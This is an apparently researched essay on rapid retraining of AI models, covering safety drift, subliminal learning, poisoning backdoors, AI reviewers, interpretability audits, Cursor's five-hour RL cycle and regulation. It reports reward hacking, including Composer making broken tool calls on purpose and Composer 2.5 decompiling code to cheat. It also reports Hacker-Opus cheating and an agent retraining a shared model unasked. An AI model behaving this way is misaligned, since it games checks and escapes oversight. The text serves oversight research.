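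The same could happen to safety. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a model that learns from users who push back when it refuses a request. Most of them have good reasons, so training on their satisfaction makes the model refuse slightly less each time, without anyone intending it. The Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may move from the version that evaluators tested, and automatically re-evaluating it if it goes past that limit. Abraham and Bucknall propose a similar trigger, but warn that companies could train models to pass the tests while they drift elsewhere. Changing some of the tests regularly would reduce this risk.

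Frequent updates are more dangerous than rare ones if each release only has to match the one before it. A quarterly release with the same total loss would be 2.6 points worse than its predecessor, and the same test would almost certainly catch that. Comparing every release with a fixed reference removes most of this disadvantage and keeps the benefit of small changes. The company will eventually have to replace the reference as its models improve, but it should do so only after a full review, because a reference that changed with every release would drift too.

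## What is lost when people no longer read the training data

Companies run release tests after a model has been trained. An older way to find faults is to read some of the training data before training starts. Someone who reads fifty of the invoice sessions at random may notice problems nobody thought to test for, such as a task that makes no sense or an agent that grovels to the customer. Agents now write many of the tasks, attempt them and choose which attempts to keep, so a company can run the whole process without anyone reading the data.

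### What readers catch and what checks it now

Four kinds of fault are easy to see in a sample, and companies now have software that looks for each of them.

| Fault | What a reader would see | What checks it now | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | A correct invoice marked as a failure | Agents that attempt the task several times, and an auditing agent that compares its own verdict with the score | Errors that the agents and the auditor share |
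| Odd format | The customer's words under the agent's name | Scripts that compare each example with the expected layout | The right layout with the wrong content |
| Leaked test | A question from the release tests | A search for the test's wording or function names | Reworded questions and renamed functions |
| Unwanted attitude | An agent that flatters the customer or hides a doubt | An AI monitor with a list of behaviours to look for | An attitude that isn't on the list |

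The last row is the hardest to automate because someone has to anticipate the attitude. MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) summarises an example from Anthropic's records. In February 2026, the company rolled back three days of a reinforcement learning run for its model Mythos Preview. The model had begun addressing a nonexistent reviewer in its code comments and had learned to add caveats to its answers because a reward for honesty gave it credit for them. Anyone who read a few transcripts would notice both habits, but a list written in advance might well have omitted them.

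By spring, new environments were arriving faster than Anthropic could vet them, and the cases its software flagged were queued for human review. The company later paused some of its training, according to Kahn (2026) in Fortune.

A training run may also start without anyone deciding to run it. In Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, an agent given a routine maintenance task retrained and replaced a shared model without being asked.

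### How much a person can read

If one retraining cycle produces a million agent runs of 20,000 tokens each, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 500 years to read them all. Each run is about 15,000 words, which takes an hour to read at 250 words a minute.

People therefore read samples. If a share *p* of the runs has a fault, the number *n* that someone must read to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example is

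n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

| Share of runs with the fault | Runs to read | Time for one person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 7.5 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.5 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 15 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 150 years |

The formula assumes that the sample is a small part of the whole. If exactly ten of a million runs are faulty, a sample of 259,000 is enough, but reading it would still take 130 years. The formula also assumes that people recognise the fault when they see it. Someone who recognises it half the time has to read about twice as much.

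Sampling works well for the first two rows of the table and badly for the others. Five people reading eight hours a day would get through 40 runs a day, which gives them a 95% chance of seeing any fault that affects at least 7% of that day's material. Over 250 working days they would read 10,000 runs, enough for the same chance of seeing a fault that affects one run in 3,300. But if the company retrained every working day, it could have released 250 versions by then.

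Few companies publish how much of their agents' output anyone reads. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three things for the public to track, including how well people oversee the actions of AI agents. The next month, a study of Anthropic's workforce compared employees' working hours with those of the agents they launched and directed. In August the agents' total was six times as large, according to *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026). Reading everything the agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff more than half of their working week. In interactive sessions, Claude spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person to answer. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers human attention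 the bottleneck.

These figures cover agents' actions in daily work, not training data. People probably read an even smaller share of training data, because training examples don't interrupt them with questions as agents do.

Companies can also keep records that nobody looks at. A letter from the office of US Representative Casar describes a cybersecurity incident during Anthropic's evaluations in April 2026 that went undetected for about three months. Anthropic started reviewing the transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The transcripts came from test runs, which people have more reason to read than training runs.

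### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reading every example would still miss some faults. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from data that seems to have nothing to do with them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to have some trait, for example with a prompt that it is obsessed with cats.
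2. The teacher produces unrelated material, such as continuations of number sequences like "845, 778, 982".
3. A "student" model trains on that material, which never mentions cats.
4. Researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student model sometimes repeats the teacher's choice in the same enthusiastic tone, as in "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" A person reading the number sequences it was trained on would find nothing to object to. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a small Qwen model. The same thing happens when the teacher writes code, and filtering the data does not prevent it.

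A few tokens in the text partly explain the effect. A teacher model that prefers cats and one that prefers owls would write the same next token at most points and differ at only a few. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work by Schrodi and colleagues in which hiding the tokens where the teachers differ from the student removed most of the effect.

The main condition is that the teacher and student share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained OLMo and Qwen models on each other's number sequences, then measured how often each student expressed the teacher's preference in 5,000 answers to 50 questions.

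| Trait | Qwen before training | Qwen after OLMo's data | OLMo before training | OLMo after Qwen's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Dog | 10.1% | 5.2% | 11.9% | 13.2% |
| Tiger | 8.4% | 2.6% | 11.3% | 6.2% |

The largest rise was 1.3 points, which is about the most that chance would produce with that many answers. The other changes were tiny or went in the wrong direction.

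Using different base models does not fully prevent traits from passing between models, however. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites a result by Draganov and colleagues in which a trait passed between different models when the teacher answered a wide range of questions. A company's training data is much more like those answers than like a list of numbers.

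*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the central result for preferences about animals, actors and politicians, but found that the strength of the effect depended on the trait, the task and the model. The effect was much larger in Qwen than in Google's Gemma, and essentially absent in Mistral's Ministral. If researchers can work out why, developers may be able to avoid the problem. Restricting the teacher to a narrower range of numbers made the effect stronger, so forcing data into a tighter format is not a defence.

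Researchers also disagree about whether the effect comes from LoRA adapters, as the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* claims. If it does, that would reassure a company that retrains all of its model's weights, but not one that makes daily repairs with adapters.

Retraining pipelines usually meet the shared-base condition, because companies use their own models to write tasks, demonstrate solutions and grade attempts. Training on a model's own answers also helps to prevent forgetting, which gives companies a good reason to continue. A model has no new trait to pick up from an identical copy of itself, so the risk comes from teachers that have changed since they split from the shared base. For example, a specialist model that has learned to flatter customers might write good maths exercises for the next general model and pass on some of its flattery through them.

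A teacher model may be able to pass on a hidden trait without writing any training data. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student trained with ordinary GRPO on its own answers picked up a hidden trait from a judge model that only scored them. The transfer stopped when the researchers removed the difference in reward between judges with and without the trait. The only evidence of such a transfer in the training data is the scores, each of which may look reasonable on its own.

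So far, most of these experiments have used harmless preferences that researchers deliberately gave the teacher model. They show that clean-looking data can carry a trait, but not how often this happens in ordinary retraining or how strong the effect would be among many other influences.

### A few hundred documents

A reader could recognise some malicious documents but would almost never come across them. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. They pretrained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights on 6 to 260 billion tokens, and about 250 malicious documents were enough to create a backdoor at every size. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training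 data, which would make large models harder to attack.

If documents average 1,000 tokens, 250 poisoned ones amount to one in every 24,000 documents in the smallest dataset and about one in a million in the largest. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a person would have to read about 72,000 documents from the smallest dataset or about three million from the largest. A larger dataset therefore makes poisoned documents harder to find by sampling, but doesn't make the attack harder.

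Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to what a retraining cycle does. This matters for a company that trains on its customers' sessions, because anyone with an account can add to the training data. Limiting the number of examples from each account would help, but not against someone with many accounts.

### AI reviewers

One counterargument is that AI can read all the training data, while people could only read samples. The million runs contain 20 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, having a model read them all would cost $20,000, less than 1% of the $2.6 million Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning.

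The best evidence that this works comes from Anthropic, whose researchers replayed the company's routine training monitors over a run of Hacker-Opus, a model that cheated on its training tasks. MINT Research reports that the monitors flagged a significant or severe problem in 97% of the environments where the model cheated at least 1% of the time. A person would need to read about 300 attempts in each environment to have a similar chance of seeing one case of cheating.

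That was a fairly easy test, because Hacker-Opus openly described its cheating in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A model that didn't mention its plans would be harder to catch. Anthropic also found that configuration errors had caused some production runs to train on the model's chain of thought. Such training can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which makes that reasoning less useful for monitoring.

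Automated checks can also beat inattentive people. Claude Code used to ask its users by default before it ran a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests and eventually stopped paying close attention. In a later trial with 1,053 paid testers, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and an automated check caught 89%, according to *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a blog post by the software company Unless. Anthropic has now made the automated check the default. These results come from people approving an agent's actions one after another while doing other work. Someone whose job is to read training data carefully would probably do better than 13.6%, though perhaps not after a thousand transcripts, when their attention might fade too.

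People are still needed even when an AI reviewer reads every run. If ten of the million runs have a serious fault, a reviewer as accurate as the earlier log detector, with its 1% false-positive rate, will flag nine or ten of them along with 10,000 sound ones. Checking the flags at an hour each would take one person five years, compared with 500 years to read every run. But a company with a daily retraining cycle would need 1,250 people to check each day's flags. In practice, it would have another model check most of them.

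AI reviewers also miss faults designed to get past them. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that data that passed automated screening could still make a small model misaligned.

### Reviewers with the same blind spots

A company often uses its own best model to review training data. If that model also wrote the data, it may miss faults that the two have in common.

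MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues that comes close to testing this. They used activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about what is going on inside another model. They gave one OLMo model a fixation on Italian food and another a fixation on military submarines, then built an oracle from each. Each oracle was good at detecting the other model's fixation and bad at detecting its own. A set of 20 models with secret words showed the same pattern. The result shows that a model can be bad at detecting a quirk it was built with, but it doesn't prove that a reviewer of transcripts would fail in the same way, because the oracles were reading a network's internal activity rather than training data.

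Shared blind spots greatly reduce the value of a second reviewer. If two reviewers each miss 5% of faults and their misses are independent, only 0.25% of faults get past both. If the second reviewer instead misses half of the faults the first one missed, and 5% of the other half, 2.6% get past both, about ten times as many.

Using a reviewer model from another developer should help with this, and a weaker outside reviewer may add more than a second copy of a stronger one. But it would not prevent subliminal learning, because a reviewer from another family would see the same harmless-looking numbers that a person sees. To prevent that, the company would have to change the model that writes or scores the data.

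### Examining the model instead of the data

When harmful training data looks fine, a company can still study what the training did to the model. One way is a behavioural audit, which looks for bad conduct in a wide range of situations. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, an AI auditor holds long conversations with the model under test.

Anthropic has used Petri to check post-training that AI agents ran. The agents tried to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). Their best method improved the safety scores, preserved the abilities the researchers measured, and worked on a model 4.5 times as large. The retrained model also behaved better under Petri. This is a success for judging training by its results. But Anthropic cautions that audits like Petri are only proxies for real-world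 misalignment and that other abilities may have got worse. It also notes that nobody had tested whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Many audits are also much smaller than this. Researchers often study emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes a model behave maliciously on unrelated questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that tests for it use from fewer than ten to about fifty questions. If 1% of possible questions would trigger the bad behaviour, a test with fifty questions has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a test with eight has about an 8% chance. The paper also shows that models with the same score on a common question set can misbehave in different ways.

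Interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, could reveal a change in a model before any question elicits it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) compared models' internal activity before and after harmful training. It identified "misaligned persona" features, patterns of activity that predict whether a model will be broadly misaligned and can cause or suppress the behaviour. Different kinds of harmful training seem to lead to much the same internal change, and *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) suggests monitoring for it. A pipeline could run this check on each new checkpoint without anyone reading the training data. The check would detect a kind of misalignment that researchers have already studied, but could easily miss others.

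Interpretability has also had some success with traits that people can't find by reading the training data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identified what a student model had learned using only its LoRA update, which it compared with directions inside the base model that correspond to particular words. This method needs neither the training data nor a specially trained interpreter, so it would suit a company that repairs its model with adapters. Because it relies on single words, it may be better at finding a love of owls than a tendency to agree with customers.

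Data attribution looks for the training examples that caused a bad behaviour. One approach uses gradients, which show how an example would push each of the model's weights. If a training example and a harmful answer push the weights in similar directions, the example may have made the answer more likely. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) applies this test to insecure code and the harmful answers that models give after training on it. It also describes earlier work that traced the misaligned persona features back to pretraining documents. Text that looked model-written, or that had the form of an instruction and a response, seemed to matter for turning those features into bad behaviour, which is a concern for pipelines that train mostly on such text.

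*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) studies how to predict misalignment from the training data, which would let a company reject a dataset before paying to train on it.

Reliable attribution would make human reading practical again, but only once someone had noticed a problem to investigate. If an audit found that a new version had started concealing its uncertainty, and attribution identified the 100 runs most likely to be responsible, five people could read them in two and a half days. They might find the cause, or only 100 ordinary-looking transcripts, which would suggest that the trait had come from the model that wrote or scored them.

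## How short the retraining cycle can get

A company that retrains every day can't wait two and a half days for people to read suspicious runs. Even if software did every step and nobody had to approve anything, the cycle would still take time, because failures have to accumulate, training steps have to run in sequence, and some mistakes appear only after days or months. Cursor has published details of a complete cycle that takes about five hours.

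### The minimum for each stage

| Stage | What sets the minimum | Would more chips shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Traffic, how rare the failure is, and how soon users react | No |
| Diagnose | A few rounds of reading, grouping and probing | Yes, to an hour or so |
| Build | Trial attempts at each new task, then repairs | Only until all the tasks run side by side |
| Train | The number of steps and the length of each | Partly |
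| Test | The longest test, or the traffic that a live trial needs | Yes for offline tests, no for live trials |
| Roll out | Copying the weights, and any deliberate staging | Hardly |

The time it takes to collect failures depends most on how many conversations the product handles. At the 0.05% failure rate in the earlier example, a service with 50,000 conversations a day produces 25 failures a day, so collecting a thousand takes 40 days.

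Diagnosis is quick because thousands of copies of a model can read logs at the same time. Pioneer Agent went from labelled logs to a retrained small model in an hour. Building training tasks takes longer when each attempt at a task takes longer. If the pipeline needs three rounds of attempts and repairs, this stage lasts at least an hour and a half with 30-minute attempts and at least a day with eight-hour attempts, however many tasks it produces. A company can skip this stage by training directly on users' reactions, as Cursor does.

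A large model can fill a terabyte, but updating its weights doesn't require copying the whole model. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview with two of the engineers, explains that only some of the weights change in a training step, so their software sends a compressed file of the changes, which can be 20 times smaller than the model. The file usually reaches a data centre on another continent in under a minute, and the servers there pause for about 30 seconds to load it. Cursor built this for training and also uses it to update the model its customers use. So at Cursor's scale, at least, when a rollout takes days, the extra time is a precaution.

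### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Composer is the model in Cursor's coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe four steps that produce a new checkpoint as often as every five hours:

1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version, and the pipeline turns billions of tokens of these sessions into rewards.
2. The trainer works out how to adjust all of the model's weights and applies the change.
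3. Test suites, including Cursor's own CursorBench, look for significant regressions.
4. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and starts collecting again.

Cursor also trains Composer in simulated environments, but it finds a programmer much harder to simulate than a programmer's computer. Training on real sessions avoids that problem but requires a lot of traffic. If a session averages 20,000 tokens, collecting two billion tokens takes 100,000 sessions, or two days of traffic for a product with 50,000 sessions a day.

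The data has to come from the version now in use, because of how the training method works. It estimates which change to the weights would raise the average reward *J*:

∇J = E[ r(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s) ]

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the model takes action *a* in situation *s*, *r* is the reward, ∇ gives the direction to move the weights, and E is the average over actions the current model takes. Once the weights change, the old records come from a different model, so averaging over them no longer gives the right direction. Trainers can correct for slightly old data, but Jackson and colleagues expect older data to make training harder. It would also raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

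This rule prevents Cursor from overlapping its stages as staff did in the 22-day example, where they saved five days by starting diagnosis while records were still coming in. Version 13 has to be in use before anyone can collect the data for version 14. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that the chips sit idle for a long time as a result.

Cursor used this method to improve Composer 1.5 and measured the effect in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions.

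| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the user's code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (how long users wait) | −10.3% |

The improvements in quality are small. If the change is relative, a 10% rate of dissatisfied follow-ups would fall to 9.7%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users or updates, so outsiders can't work out the gain per cycle. The test also shares a weakness with OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o. Part of Composer's reward comes from its edits, so the first measure is close to what training had been optimising.

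### Two tricks that Composer learned

When training Composer, Cursor at first threw out any example in which the model called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. For example, if it completes a task 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, a real attempt earns −0.6 on average. A broken call earns more, because the example is discarded and the reward is zero. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

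Composer's other, subtler trick was to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky, since it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Questions are often useful, but nothing in the reward limited them, and without a correction the model would have edited less and less. Staff caught this because they were monitoring the share of responses with edits, and they changed the reward. The first measure in the A/B test could easily have failed to show the problem, since users keep a larger share of edits when a model makes only safe ones.

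Jackson and colleagues argue that models have a harder time getting away with cheating when real users provide the rewards, because people with work to do will object, and each trick serves as a bug report. In simulated training, a successful cheat produces a higher score. Composer 2.5, for example, recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file and decompiled Java code to reconstruct an interface, and Cursor needed monitoring agents to detect these cheats.

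The argument holds for failures that users notice. Composer is a favourable case because programmers can run the code it writes, but users didn't complain about most of the failures that Potts and Sudhof studied. Faster retraining also gives staff less time to react. If they take two days to notice a trick, the model will have gone through nine more updates by then.

### Faster and later figures

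Tab, Cursor's autocomplete model, had a still shorter loop in September 2025. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that releasing a new version and gathering enough responses for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, or about 25 to 33 million in that time. Users accept or reject a suggestion almost immediately.

In a simplified version of Tab's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns

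0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

on average, so the model learns to show only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying the two gives about 1% more accepted suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The main benefit was fewer interruptions.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) reproduced Cursor's method with a 1.5-billion-weight model and 3,000 training examples. The model's average code-completion score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, while a 32-billion-weight model in the same family scored 6.5. But an AI judge replaced users in both training and the final test, so the model may have partly learned what that judge scores highly. The judge also responded on demand, which removed the wait for user feedback that limits a real cycle.

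I found no later measurement shorter than these. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, a few weeks after Composer 2 came out in March 2026, Cassano put the cycle at "every few hours". Cursor was trying to shorten it while the team worked out the right settings, but expected to lengthen it again as the agent took on longer tasks. The announcement of Composer 2.5 gives no cycle time. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026). *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product became Grok Build on 30 November.

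A five-hour cycle is therefore achievable for a narrow kind of update. Composer does one job in one product, and its users respond within an hour. The model also has to be good before the cycle begins, because people won't use a bad one and there would be no usage to learn from. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies much of the infrastructure, called the real-time stage "the cherry on top". Cursor teaches reasoning and tool use in simulation, where the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and the attempts can be compared. A real request gets only one attempt, which rules out GRPO and makes the reward much noisier.

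### Waiting that more chips don't remove

Reinforcement learning steps must run in order because each step's attempts need the weights that the previous step produced, as SemiAnalysis describes. A run of 500 steps at 30 minutes each takes 250 hours, or more than ten days. With twice as many chips, a company can make twice as many attempts and get a more reliable update from each step, but each step still has to wait for the previous one to finish.

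Slow attempts lengthen each training step if the trainer waits for every attempt to finish. Suppose attempts take ten minutes on average but the slowest takes 50. Each step then takes at least 50 minutes, and the chips making the attempts are busy for only a fifth of that time.

In simulated training, Cursor avoids most of the waiting. New attempts always start from the latest weights, and the trainer uses results as they arrive, even if the weights have changed since an attempt began. Dzhulgakov told Sequoia Capital that using slightly outdated data might lose a few percent, while alternating between attempts and training leaves half the capacity idle. A step takes 5 to 15 minutes, so 500 steps take roughly two to five days. But by the time a 50-minute attempt ends, the model is three to ten versions newer than when it started, which limits how much a company can overlap attempts with training.

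The five-hour cycle is slow compared with that pace. Each cycle seems to consist of one very large step, and 500 cycles would take 104 days. Companies that need to teach a model something substantial will still do it mostly in simulation.

The longer a task takes, the later feedback on it arrives. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours before a user looks at the result. The feedback will be rarer but clearer, because the user will be judging a finished piece of work. If each task took a week, a company that trained only on this feedback, and always used data from its latest model, could take at most 52 training steps a year.

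Some of this delay will shrink as models get faster, since a programming job that takes a person a week may take an agent a few hours. The rest depends on events outside the computer. An agent that plans a sales campaign has to wait for customers to decide whether to buy, and one that designs a crop trial has to wait for the harvest.

A company could instead train on an early estimate, such as a judge's score of the campaign plan on the first day. That would shorten the cycle again, but the model would learn to write plans that the judge scores highly, and nobody would know for months whether those scores were right.

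### What speeding up one stage achieves

A larger update might have a 60-day cycle, with 30 days for research (finding failures, building tasks and trying out fixes), 15 for training, 10 for testing and 5 for rollout. If AI agents made the research ten times faster, it would take 3 days and the whole cycle would take 33, making it about 1.8 times as fast.

The general rule, known in computing as Amdahl's law, is

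speed-up = 1 / ( 1 − f + f/k )

where *f* is the share of the time that the faster stage used to take and *k* is how much faster it has become. With *f* at one half, the speed-up can never exceed 2, even if the research takes no time at all.

| Stages that become ten times faster | Cycle time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | 1 |
| Research | 33 days | 1.8 |
| Research and training | 19.5 days | 3.1 |
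| Research, training and testing | 10.5 days | 5.7 |
| All four | 6 days | 10 |

Retraining daily would require the company to speed up its cycle 60 times, so making all four stages ten times faster would still leave it far short. In the second row, testing and rollout take up almost half of the cycle, up from a quarter, so a company that wanted to shorten the cycle further would try to speed up those stages next.

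The law assumes that the stages are independent, but they aren't entirely. Good research can shorten training. Foster and colleagues, for example, reached their final accuracy in about a third of the steps by choosing better problems. A similar saving from faster research would cut training to 5 days and the cycle to 23. Faster research can also lengthen the cycle, because ten times as many promising checkpoints would need ten times as much testing.

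### Outside testing and legal duties

Companies rarely publish how long their safety tests take. Anthropic tested one instruction for Claude Code internally for several weeks. Some tests require people to use a model for a while. According to AI Engineer, the practical test for the first Composer was whether Cursor's own developers would choose it for their daily work.

The clearest figure for outside testing comes from an executive order that President Trump issued on 2 June 2026. Under the order, developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before a wider release (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*). The next step is a limited release to trusted partners. The scheme covers models whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold. It is voluntary, and the order states that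 it should not be read as a licensing requirement.

A 30-day government review would lengthen the 33-day cycle in the example to 63 days, which is longer than the company needed before it automated its research. The company could still release a new version every day if reviews ran in parallel, but the government would have 30 versions under review at any time, and each would be a month old when it reached users.

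It is unclear whether an update to a model that has already been through the process would need another 30 days. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell, among other things, which models it covers.

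The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, also tests models before release under agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work, so far on a voluntary basis.

California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It requires them to publish a transparency report at or before the release of any new or "substantially modified" frontier model, according to the National Law Review. Companies can publish the report on the day of release, so the rule adds paperwork but doesn't require them to wait.

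Small updates are harder to classify. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill uses the phrase "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", which leaves a lot to judgment. One five-hour update to a model like Composer would probably not qualify, but a month of them is 144 updates, which could together produce a very different model even if no single update was substantial. Computing power might be a better guide than the size of each change. Cursor used more computing power to post-train Composer 1.5 than the original developer had used to pretrain the base model, and a regulator could reasonably call that a substantial modification.

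New York and Illinois have similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to the news site The Paypers. The Illinois law adds annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes, but a yearly audit doesn't delay any particular release.

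The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat further training by the same provider as part of one model's life cycle, so an update does not normally count as a new model. The provider must keep managing the risks throughout that life cycle.

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of oversight: internal controls during training and deployment, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a board committee. None of these layers is tied to a particular release.

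A company could therefore make small updates every few hours and put only its larger versions through outside review. That would be defensible if it also adopted the limit on drift that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes, so that small updates would trigger a new review once they added up to a large enough change.

### Plausible minimum times

These estimates assume a large product, failures common enough to collect quickly, and no outside review. A 30-day review would take up most of the cycle in every row except the last.

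For a prompt change, running the tests takes most of the time. Updating an adapter takes about an hour for users to react, an hour for diagnosis and training, and one to ten hours for testing. A full post-training run takes about a day to find failures and build tasks, two to ten days for 500 training steps, and one to three days each for testing and staged release. Actual intervals between releases are longer. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* dates Composer 2 to March, and Composer 2.5 came out about two months later on the same base model.

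The estimate for a new base model is the roughest. Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX, in April 2026. Grok 4.5, the first model they trained together, came out in July (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). That suggests about three months, but SpaceXAI may have begun pretraining before April. Grok 4.6 followed within five weeks, probably too soon for another new base model.

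| Update | Minimum cycle time | Measured or estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt change | About an hour | Estimated |
| Adapter | 3 to 12 hours | Estimated, though Pioneer Agent's run from labelled logs to retrained model took a measured hour |
| Small update to all the weights, in one product | 5 hours | Measured at Cursor |
| Full post-training run | 5 to 17 days | Estimated, partly from Cursor's measured step times |
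| New base model | About 3 months | Estimated from announcement dates |

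## Whether fast retraining amounts to continual learning

Cursor can train a new version of Composer on its users' reactions within five hours, but every user gets the same version. A person who learns on the job also picks up things that apply only to that job.

### One odd rule

On Monday, a clerk tells an AI bookkeeper how the firm splits bills from Harlow Freight, an imaginary haulage company. The warehouse pays 70% and the shop pays 30%, except in December, when the shop pays everything. Two managers agreed on this arrangement years ago, and no other firm uses it.

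Suppose the bookkeeper has frozen weights and a file of notes. It gets the next bill right because the correction is in its context, and it writes the rule down. On Tuesday, a new session reads the note and does the same. But if the note says only "split Harlow 70/30", the bookkeeper will make a mistake in December. It also gains no general skill, so at another firm it's just as likely to overlook a similar agreement.

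Now suppose the bookkeeper keeps no notes, but its developer retrains the shared model every night. The developer may never see the correction, because many businesses don't allow training on their records. Even if it does, it shouldn't train the model on the rule itself, or the model might start splitting Harlow's bills for other customers. Training on similar cases from many firms could teach the model to check for a standing agreement before charging a bill to two departments. That would help every customer, but on Tuesday the bookkeeper still wouldn't know about the 70/30 split.

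Finally, the firm could have its own adapter, which software updates after each correction. One sentence from a clerk is too little to train on, so the software has to turn it into practice bills. These should include bills the rule doesn't cover, some from December and some from other hauliers, so that the model doesn't learn to split those as well. After training, the rule takes up no space in the model's context. But if the managers end their agreement in March, someone has to train the rule out, and when a better model comes out, the firm has to repeat all its training.

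| Property | Notes only | Daily retraining only | Notes and daily retraining | Separate weights for each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Yes | No | Yes | Only if the correction stays in the context until training finishes |
| Needs few examples | Yes, for facts and rules | No | Yes for facts and rules, no for most skills | Only if software can generate good practice from one case |
| Persistent | As long as the model keeps and reads the note | Yes, unless later training erases it | Yes | Until the base model changes |
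| Cumulative | Weak so far | Yes, for skills that many customers need | Disputed | In principle, but forgetting gets in the way |
| Private where needed | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Notes and daily retraining make up for most of each other's weaknesses, but it is unclear whether either teaches the bookkeeper a skill that only one firm needs and that takes long practice to learn.

### The case for equivalence

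*When Memories Get Good* predicts that combining notes with retraining will be enough for most purposes, and will become "functionally identical" to continual learning as the interval between versions shrinks. Notes pass local knowledge on to the next version, and retraining makes that version more capable. The paper also considers a model that updates its own weights. Such a model would still need somewhere to store its latest experiences and to keep private details separate from its weights. If it trained a copy of itself on the useful lessons every hour and then switched to the copy, it would work much like a frozen model with notes and hourly retraining.

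The notes have to fit in the context. The author estimates that they would fill the free half in 50 days at 10,000 tokens a day, but considers that rate close to a worst case because most notes can be short pointers to longer documents stored elsewhere. At 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days. The Harlow rule takes about 40 tokens, so the space could hold about 12,500 rules of that length.

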